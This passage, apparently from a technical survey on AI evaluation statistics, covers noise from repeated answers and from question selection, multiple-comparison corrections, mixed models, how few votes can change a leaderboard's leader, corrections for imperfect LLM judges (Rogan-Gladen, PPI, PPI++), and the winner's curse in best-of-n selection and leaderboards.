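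Evaluators can reduce the randomness in a model's answers by averaging several answers to each question, but they need more questions to reduce the luck of which ones were chosen. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and two-thirds of the variance in its score comes from the answers. Averaging two answers to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Four answers to each of 500 questions do not count as 2,000 independent results, because answers to the same question share its difficulty.

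Averaging helps most when combined with pairing, which removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. Wang gives figures for a model that solves half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test. Without either method, a gap between two models must reach 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In another example, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point differed by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging over five successive checkpoints of each version raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

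Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness with less computation by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose its most likely next word. At temperature zero, a model will always get a true-or-false question right if it had a 60% chance of answering correctly, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. This replaces the randomness with larger differences between questions, which averaging repeated answers cannot reduce, and it can also change the average score. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

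Repeats also show how consistent a model is from run to run, which an average score hides. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers describe more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which agents often succeeded at a task on one run and failed it on the next. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks, which its developers can then work on, while the other fails different tasks each time.

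### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the 500 questions are about 100 passages, with five questions on each. If the differences between A and B have a correlation of *c* within a passage, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4*c*. A correlation of 0.2 raises the paired standard error from 2.0 to 2.7 points. A correlation of 1 raises it to 4.5, because the 500 questions then provide only as much information as 100 independent ones.

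Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds the products of errors on questions from the same group and so needs no estimate of *c*. On real results from Anthropic's models, this error was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

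How an evaluator should group questions depends on the conclusion they want to draw. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, the number of unresolved gaps in the top ten rose from four to six out of nine. This calculation is right for a claim about subjects in general, including ones the test leaves out, but too cautious for a claim about only those 14.

### Comparing many models

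A 5% threshold allows a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons between equally good models. A table of four models allows six pairwise comparisons, and a table of ten allows 45. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 questions. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of 2,000 simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

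The correction makes each claim harder to establish. Six models make 15 pairs, so the threshold falls from 5% to 0.33%, and a gap must reach 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.96. For models like A and B, that is about 6 points on 500 questions. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found significant differences in five pairs without a correction and three with one. One of the three narrowly missed the threshold under a different but equally defensible method, so even a corrected result can depend on the choice of method.

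*evalci* (2026) compared nine models on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 14,042 questions. It applied Holm's correction, a less strict version of Bonferroni's, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 points. It used only published overall scores, so it could not benefit from pairing. For tests with fewer than 100 samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends intervals with Šidák's correction, which is also slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. None of these corrections adjusts the top score, which tends to be too high because of the winner's curse.

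### These questions, or questions like them

Whether A and B differ also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), a report from the US standards agency, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions like them.

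If A and B each gave the same answers on every run, B's 3-point lead in benchmark accuracy would be exact, with no interval. Its lead in generalized accuracy would still have a standard error of 2.0 points, because other questions might favour A. The spread of scores across reruns therefore measures uncertainty only about benchmark accuracy. Wang criticizes published evaluations that use this spread as their only error bar, since most readers want to know about the underlying ability.

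Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer. An AI model with an ability of 0.85 has a 70% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0, a 46% chance on one that is a unit harder, and an 86% chance on one that is a unit easier. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a wider distribution and estimates that distribution from all the models' answers together. Averaging a model's chance of success over the distribution predicts its accuracy on new questions.

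The idea is closely related to pairing. Mandujano Reyes shows that a simpler mixed model, with a model effect and a question effect added together, gives exactly the paired test when there are only two models. Leaving out the question effect loses the benefit of pairing. In the comparison of six models, including only subjects gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference between two models, and adding the individual questions reduced it to 1.30.

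Keller and colleagues tested their method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid but wider intervals. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide because it includes random variation from the choice of questions, which is irrelevant to that measure. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

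The estimated difficulties also show that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, one set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether arguments are valid. Their results on the penguin problems were more consistent between attempts but varied more between questions.

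The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. One is that each question has a single difficulty for all models, which is wrong for a model that is unusually good at chemistry and weak elsewhere. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and it claims greater precision only for mixed models that fit well.

### Tests with very few data points

The usual error bars become unreliable on small tests. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly has a standard error of zero by the formula above, as if its score were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which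 combines the data with a stated prior belief about the score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%.

Agent tests can be smaller still, because one attempt at a task may cost hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute designed to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It is a Bayesian approach related to the mixed model above, and it arranges results in levels, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects. Estimates at each level use information from the other levels, which is called partial pooling.

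As a simplified example, suppose success rates across a set of tasks average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at one task. Ten attempts are weak evidence, so partial pooling moves the estimate for that task from 90% down to about 75%. With 90 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate would be about 87%.

Pooling also stops the largest test from dominating an overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Counting every question equally gives an overall score of 78%, but HiBayES puts overall performance about midway between the two subjects' scores. Which number is better depends on how much coding should count.

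Luettgau and colleagues also tried HiBayES on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task and model. Models usually passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, and a version of HiBayES that allowed for this pattern fitted the data better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

With so little data, the prior can strongly influence the result, and Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what the prior implies before fitting the statistical model. They also call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is a doubtful rule. A model with very few results has a wide interval that can contain almost any other model's, so two models could be called equivalent when there is too little evidence to tell whether they differ.

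### How few votes can change the top of a leaderboard

Some leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, have no answer key. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they could remove to change the model in first place. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

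In a dataset of 57,477 votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. GPT-4-0125-preview had led it by a tiny margin, and the two votes recorded losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models can share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Removing 29 votes changed which models were in first place in that ranking. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work on deliberate manipulation, in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could change the top rankings.

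These are worst cases, and removing votes at random has far less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards they tested, the leader never changed. Rankings outside AI can have the same weakness. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a Bradley–Terry ranking of the NBA. The two-vote result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied, so their order meant little.

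The ranking on MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust. Changing the top model required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and better questions explain this. But MT-bench included only six models, and larger performance gaps between them could also explain it.

### Errors that more questions leave in place

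Adding questions narrows the interval but does not remove a grader's bias. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the grader scores B 3 points too high because of its style. With 500 questions, the paired interval runs from −1.0 to +7.0, which includes the true difference of zero. With 50,000 questions, it runs from +2.6 to +3.4, which wrongly indicates that B is better.

Pairing removes a grading error only if the error affects both models equally, and repeated attempts don't help if the answer key is wrong. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* gives an example from τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents. Mistakes in its answer key made agents look overconfident when they had solved a task and correctly said so. After the Princeton researchers restricted the test to tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's stated confidence matched its results better.

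## Correcting an imperfect judge with a small set of human labels

Having people grade every answer would remove a judge's bias, but few developers can afford it. A cheaper method is to have people grade only a calibration set of a few hundred answers, then use their grades to work out how far off the judge's scores are.

### Working backwards from the judged rate

Let θ be a model's true rate, the share of its answers that are good, and let *p* be its judged rate, the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share 1 − FNR of the good answers and a share FPR of the bad ones, so

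*p* = (1 − FNR)θ + FPR(1 − θ) = FPR + *J*θ

A model with no good answers would still have a judged rate equal to the FPR, and each extra point of true rate adds *J* points. Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (*p* − FPR) / *J*

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

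Suppose a judge has an FNR of 0.10 and an FPR of 0.30, so *J* is 0.60. It accepts 60% of model A's answers and 66% of model B's. The formula gives true rates of 50% and 60%. The judge's errors raised both models' scores and shrank the gap between them from 10 points to 6.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, uses a judge with the same error rates to show that the direction of the bias depends on the model's true rate. Below a true rate of 75%, which is FPR/(FPR + FNR) for this judge, wrongly accepted answers outnumber wrongly rejected ones and the judged rate is too high, while above 75% it is too low. A model that improved from 50% to 90% would appear to have gone from 60% to 84%.

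Now suppose B writes more persuasively than A, so the judge accepts 45% of B's bad answers instead of 30%. For B, *J* is then only 0.45, and the true rate is (0.66 − 0.45)/0.45, or about 47%. B is now worse than A, although the judged rates haven't changed. Only human labels on B's own answers can show which case is real.

### Why a low *J* makes the correction unstable

When the true rate changes by one point, the judged rate changes by only *J* points. Working backwards, an error of one point in the judged rate becomes an error of 1/*J* points in the estimated true rate. Variance is measured in squared errors, so it grows by 1/*J*². The full formula also includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates:

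Var(θ) ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + θ² FNR(1 − FNR)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Dividing by *J*² multiplies the variance by 2.8 when *J* is 0.60 and by 25 when it is 0.20.

For model A, with 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 5.2 points. Even with an unlimited number of judged answers, it would only fall to 4.6. But 200 human labels on a random sample of A's answers would give a standard error of 3.5 points without any judge, so the developer would do better to use the human labels alone than to rely on this judge.

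Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the FPR and FNR are equal and the judge can grade unlimited answers, their condition requires a *J* of at least 0.71. At a *J* of 0.80, the condition is met for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met it, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

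The corrected score can even be less accurate than the raw score. If a model's true rate is 70%, the judge in the example accepts about 72% of its answers. With the same sample sizes as before, the raw score is typically off by about 2.5 points and the corrected score by 4.8. But a developer can't know in advance that the bias will be this small. In simulations with this judge, Lee and colleagues found that 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

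Developers can also reduce the variance by choosing the mix of labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad answers to get rough error rates, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. This works because the Rogan–Gladen method uses the labels only to measure error rates, so the calibration set doesn't need the same share of good answers as the test.

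### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is simpler. Count an accepted answer as 1 and a rejected one as 0. The judge's error on an answer is its grade minus the human grade, and the estimate is

θ = *p* − (average error on the calibration set)

In the example, the judge wrongly accepts 15% of A's answers (30% of the bad half) and wrongly rejects 5%, so its average error is +10 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 60% score gives 50%. If the judge's FPR on B is really 0.45, its average error on B is +19 points, and PPI correctly gives 47%.

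PPI corrects for a judge's errors even when they aren't random, as long as the calibration answers are a random sample of the answers being scored. If the judge overrates long answers, the sample will contain long answers in about the right proportion, so the average error will include the effect.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(θ) = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *s*²/*m*

where *s*² is the variance of the judge's errors and *m* is the size of the calibration set. The formula does not divide by *J*, so a weak judge can't make the variance explode. But a weak judge's errors vary a lot, and subtracting their average can add more noise than the extra judged answers remove.

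PPI++ solves this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

θ = *h* + λ(*p* − *p*ᶜ)

Here *h* is the share of calibration answers that people accept, and *p*ᶜ is the share of them that the judge accepts. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. Suppose people accept 52% of 200 answers, and the judge accepts 63% of those but only 60% of 1,000 others. The judge's grades suggest that the 200 answers were slightly better than average by luck. PPI subtracts the full 3-point difference between the judge's two rates from the human figure, giving 49%. PPI++ with a λ of 0.52 subtracts 1.6 points, giving 50.4%.

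The value of λ that minimizes the variance is

λ = [*n*/(*n* + *m*)] × *J*θ(1 − θ) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

In practice, developers estimate the judge's weight from the data. The weight shrinks towards zero along with *J*, so a judge that is no better than chance gets none. The table gives the standard errors for a model with a true rate of 50%, using 200 human labels and 1,000 other answers graded only by the judge. The weaker judge has an FPR of 0.50 and an FNR of 0.30.

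| Method | Standard error, *J* = 0.60 | Standard error, *J* = 0.20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 points | 18.6 points |
| PPI | 3.4 points | 4.7 points |
| PPI++ | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |

With the better judge, PPI++ makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 290 would be without a judge. Having the judge grade unlimited answers would raise that only to 320, because its grades are only loosely related to the human ones.

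The Rogan–Gladen method does so badly here because it ignores the share of good answers in the random calibration set, which is itself an estimate of the true rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with a random calibration set and large samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than PPI for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also proved that for pass-or-fail grades, a well-tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance any standard method can reach. In their simulations with a *J* of 0.20, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

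Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each pair had between 414 and 494 votes, and they used a random 10% as the calibration set. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had *J* values between 0.14 and 0.46. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, intervals around the raw judged rate missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

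PPI++ was clearly the best of these corrections, but 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges saved no human labour. They might help more with a larger calibration set, where λ is easier to estimate, but the gain would still be small at such low values of *J*.

When a judge gives ratings from 1 to 5, a single multiplier may not fit, because the step from 4 to 5 can correspond to a larger difference in human score than the step from 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues instead use the calibration set to estimate the average human score for each judge rating. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the steps were uneven, and both methods remained valid.

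### Using one calibration set for several models

With a separate calibration set of 200 labels for each model, comparing 20 models would take 4,000 labels, and each new model would take 200 more. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the Rogan–Gladen method needs far fewer labels because one calibration set works for all of them.

PPI can't share labels in this way, even if the judge's error rates are constant, because its average error still changes with the true rate. In the example, the judge overstates A's true rate of 50% by 10 points but B's true rate of 60% by only 6. Subtracting A's average error from B's judged rate would therefore give 56% instead of 60%. Lee and colleagues simulated this problem by keeping the true rate of the test answers at 50% and varying the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. In the same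 setup, PPI with the example's judge would give estimates from 40% to 60%, depending on the calibration set. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI++ to another model's labels requires setting λ to 1/*J*, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

With shared calibration, the FPR cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other:

θ(B) − θ(A) = (*p*(B) − *p*(A)) / *J*

If *J* is positive, the corrected gap has the same sign as the raw gap. Shared calibration can therefore change the size of a model's lead, but it cannot reverse a ranking that the judge got wrong.

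If the judge's error rates on B differ from the shared ones, the bias in B's corrected rate is

[(1 − θ)ΔFPR − θΔFNR] / *J*

where ΔFPR and ΔFNR are B's error rates minus the shared ones, θ is B's true rate, and *J* is the shared value. In the example, an FPR that is 0.15 higher on B adds 0.53 × 0.15/0.60, or 13 points. That is the difference between 47% and 60%.

Fiedler simulated this for two models with a true gap of 5 points. In one set of simulations, *J* was 0.30 for the first model and between 0.30 and 0.60 for the second. When the two values differed by 0.30, shared calibration gave a more biased estimate of the gap than the raw scores did, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ intervals contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time.

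### A confident answer with the wrong sign

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key supplied the true scores. The judges, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. Shared calibration used only Qwen's answers, to simulate a developer who has human labels for an older model's answers but no budget to label a new model's.

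On the remaining questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The table shows the estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals. The two methods with separate calibration used twice as many labels as shared calibration.

| Method | Judge: Gemma 4 31B | Judge: Mistral Large |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw judged rates | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
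| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

Both judges rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% to 3% of Qwen's, which was enough to put Qwen ahead in the raw scores. One possible reason is that Gemma sometimes gave a correct answer with little reasoning, which a judge that can't see the final answer would have to reject. Shared calibration then divided this incorrect gap by the *J* measured on Qwen (0.53 for one judge and 0.38 for the other), which made it about twice as large for the first judge and two and a half times as large for the second.

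Separate calibration removed the false confidence from the Rogan–Gladen estimates but made their intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead by about 9 points, and neither of its intervals in the table includes the true value. An unlucky split may explain part of this error, because PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when *J* is low and the two judges shared the same calibration questions.

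### Two checks and their cost

Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. The first tests whether *J* is high enough on each model for the estimates to be stable. The second, for shared calibration, tests whether the difference in *J* between the models is small compared with its uncertainty. Both checks would have clearly failed in biology. Mistral Large had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, which is hardly better than chance. For Gemma 4 31B, the difference in *J* was 0.35, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.51.

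Fiedler treats the checks as warnings, because a comparison can pass them and still be wrong. In mathematics, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero for both judges. Shared calibration nevertheless gave Qwen a statistically significant lead of 5.7 points with one judge and 8.9 with the other.

Engineering questions show a weakness in the second check. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in *J* again included zero, but shared calibration put Gemma ahead by 20.8 points (interval 12.2 to 31.9) when its true lead was 1.2. The judge was more lenient with Gemma. It accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, and it rejected 30% of Gemma's right answers and 35% of Qwen's. Leniency raises the FPR and lowers the FNR, and these changes partly cancel in *J* but add up in the bias.

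In the worked example, raising the FPR on B from 0.30 to 0.35 and lowering the FNR from 0.10 to 0.05 leaves *J* at 0.60 but inflates B's corrected rate by 8 points. Developers should therefore compare the FPR and FNR separately across models. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates, but the formal check uses only their sum.

The checks also need human labels on every model, which cancels much of the labelling that shared calibration saves. Suppose a developer labels 100 good and 100 bad answers from each of A and B, and the true FPR on B is 0.45. The true difference in *J* is then 0.15, but the 95% interval around the estimated difference is about ±0.16, so the check would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take almost 900 labels in total.

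A developer with that many labels can calibrate each model separately and has little reason to share a calibration between models. Fiedler notes that sharing can still save work later, once the developer has established that a particular judge is stable across a given set of models. But a new model would be outside that set, and developers usually most want to evaluate new models.

### Judges that grade their own work or barely beat chance

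A judge may be more lenient with its own answers than with another model's. If it accepts more of its own bad answers and rejects fewer of its own good ones, its *J* may hardly change, as with Mistral Large in engineering. Human labels on only the other model's answers would not reveal this leniency either. A developer who uses one of the competing models as the judge therefore needs human labels on the answers of both.

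Models can also judge their own work poorly without showing obvious favouritism. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and chose one. The study found no evidence that the chosen experiment was better than the one the agent had written first.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. If the model is equally likely to err whichever proposal is better, its FPR and FNR are both 0.40 and its *J* is 0.20. Because the sample is small, the true *J* could be anywhere between about 0 and 0.4. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing, including the lowest,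 at about 41%.

To estimate a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 2 points, a developer needs 625 human judgements. If the judge model has a *J* of 0.20, the Rogan–Gladen method would need about 15,600 of its judgements for the same precision, even if its error rates were known exactly.

Some of the errors Baig and colleagues found were also systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the researchers' rubric in their instructions warned against this. On 18 pairs written for the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

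Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, which raised its *J* from about −0.04 to 0.20. The model was the same at both settings, so a calibration set is valid only for the settings the developer used to collect it.

### When the human labels are wrong

The methods so far treat the human labels as true scores. Lee and colleagues say so explicitly, and assume that people agree or that some procedure settles their disagreements. But raters often disagree, so many labels are probably wrong.

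With separate calibration for each model, PPI and PPI++ estimate the share of answers that people would accept, including those they accept by mistake. Suppose 10% of human labels are wrong at random. A model with a true rate of 50% still scores 50%, but one with a true rate of 60% scores 58%. The gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 8, but their ranking stays the same.

Shared calibration can produce the opposite error. Suppose the judge is perfect, but 10% of the human labels on A's answers are wrong, and half of A's answers are good. The judge will then appear to have an FPR and an FNR of 0.10, and so a *J* of 0.80. If the judge correctly gives B 60%, the correction raises this to (0.60 − 0.10)/0.80, or 62.5%. The method overcorrects because it treats labelling mistakes as judge errors.

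Agreement between people gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. If two graders make independent and symmetric errors, the chance that they agree is (1 + *J*₁*J*₂)/2, where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are their values of *J*. In TASTE, other researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time. If the labels and the researchers were equally reliable, each would have a *J* of 0.73, and about 13% of the labels would be wrong. Fable 5's *J* would then be 0.20/0.73, or 0.27, which means an accuracy of 64% instead of 60%. The labels are probably better than this, because they were selected more strictly than the choices used to check them. Fable 5's accuracy on these pairs is therefore likely to be between 60% and 64%.

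To get labels this reliable, Baig and colleagues had researchers score the proposals alone, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Before discussion, other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% among revised preferences held with strong confidence. The benchmark includes only pairs with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Anthropic explains this choice in a blog post about the benchmark, saying that the right answer is unclear when people disagree.

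Keeping only the clear cases is reasonable for a benchmark but risky for a calibration set. The measured *J* then describes the judge's performance on clear cases, but the correction applies it to the doubtful ones too. PPI has the same problem, because the labelled answers are no longer a random sample. It is safer to keep the doubtful cases and spend more effort on each, for example by collecting several labels or having raters discuss their reasons.

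More human labels don't help when people and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose half of B's answers are bad, and a fifth of the bad ones are so convincing that both the judge and the human raters accept them. If neither makes any other errors, the judge and the raters will agree on every answer in the calibration set, and every method in this section will estimate that 60% of B's answers are good, when only 50% are. The developer could discover the error only by using a stricter standard, such as running the code or checking the answer's sources.

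## Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates

The corrections so far apply to candidates that a developer chose before seeing their scores, but developers often use the scores to choose. A developer may draw *n* answers from a model and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-*n* selection), or adopt whichever model tops a leaderboard. A high score can come from high quality or from a grading error in the candidate's favour, and the top candidate usually has some of each. Its score therefore tends to be too high. This bias, called the winner's curse, occurs even if the grader's errors average zero across all the candidates.

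Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the grader adds an independent normal error with the same mean and variance. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average they contribute equally to the highest score, and the true quality of the highest-scoring answer averages about 1.77. A grader with no error would pick an answer whose quality averages 2.51.

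| Answers drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality available |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Drawing more answers keeps improving the winner in this example, but the overstatement grows just as fast.

The general formula appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If true quality has a mean of μ and the errors have a mean of *b*, a candidate with an observed score of *s* has an expected true quality of

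μ + *k*(*s* − μ − *b*), where *k* = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The factor *k* is 0.5 in the example. With an error variance of 3, it would be 0.25, and the best of 100 would score 5.02 but have a quality of 1.25. The formula assumes that the error is independent of quality and that both are normally distributed, although it also holds approximately for any small, bounded error. This kind of loss is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

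### Leaderboards and self-improvement

Luck in the choice of questions can cause the winner's curse on a leaderboard even if every grade is right. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the effect on SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 models tied for first by solving 79.2% of the 500 tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranked the models on those tasks, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this gap over 5,000 draws, scaled it to 500 tasks, and estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. Each leader came first in at most 31% of the draws, and the third-place model came first in 26%.

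The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still be real improvements, because selection inflated both the old and new records, and some of the inflation cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

The problem is worse when a system selects repeatedly on a small test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 questions the loop never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

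Most rewrites after the first round did harm, and only 4% to 39% improved on the version they would replace. This makes the curse stronger. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The rewrite will still seem to help 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of 2.6 points in those cases. A loop that tests each round on new questions can therefore get steadily worse while every change it accepts looks like an improvement. Reusing the same questions may slow this decline, because the current version's lucky score is hard to beat, but it can also block real improvements.

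### The ceiling on resampling

With a pass-or-fail verifier, a developer can keep drawing answers until one passes. If a share *p* of the model's answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

(1 − FNR)*p* / [(1 − FNR)*p* + FPR(1 − *p*)]

Suppose 10% of answers are correct, the FNR is 0.10 and the FPR is 0.05. Of every 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 67% of the time, however many answers the developer draws. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts. If *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer (0.135 here), the chance of getting a correct answer after at most *n* attempts is the ceiling (67% here) multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

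| Attempts allowed | At least one answer is correct | The submitted answer is correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% |
| 50 | 99% | 67% |

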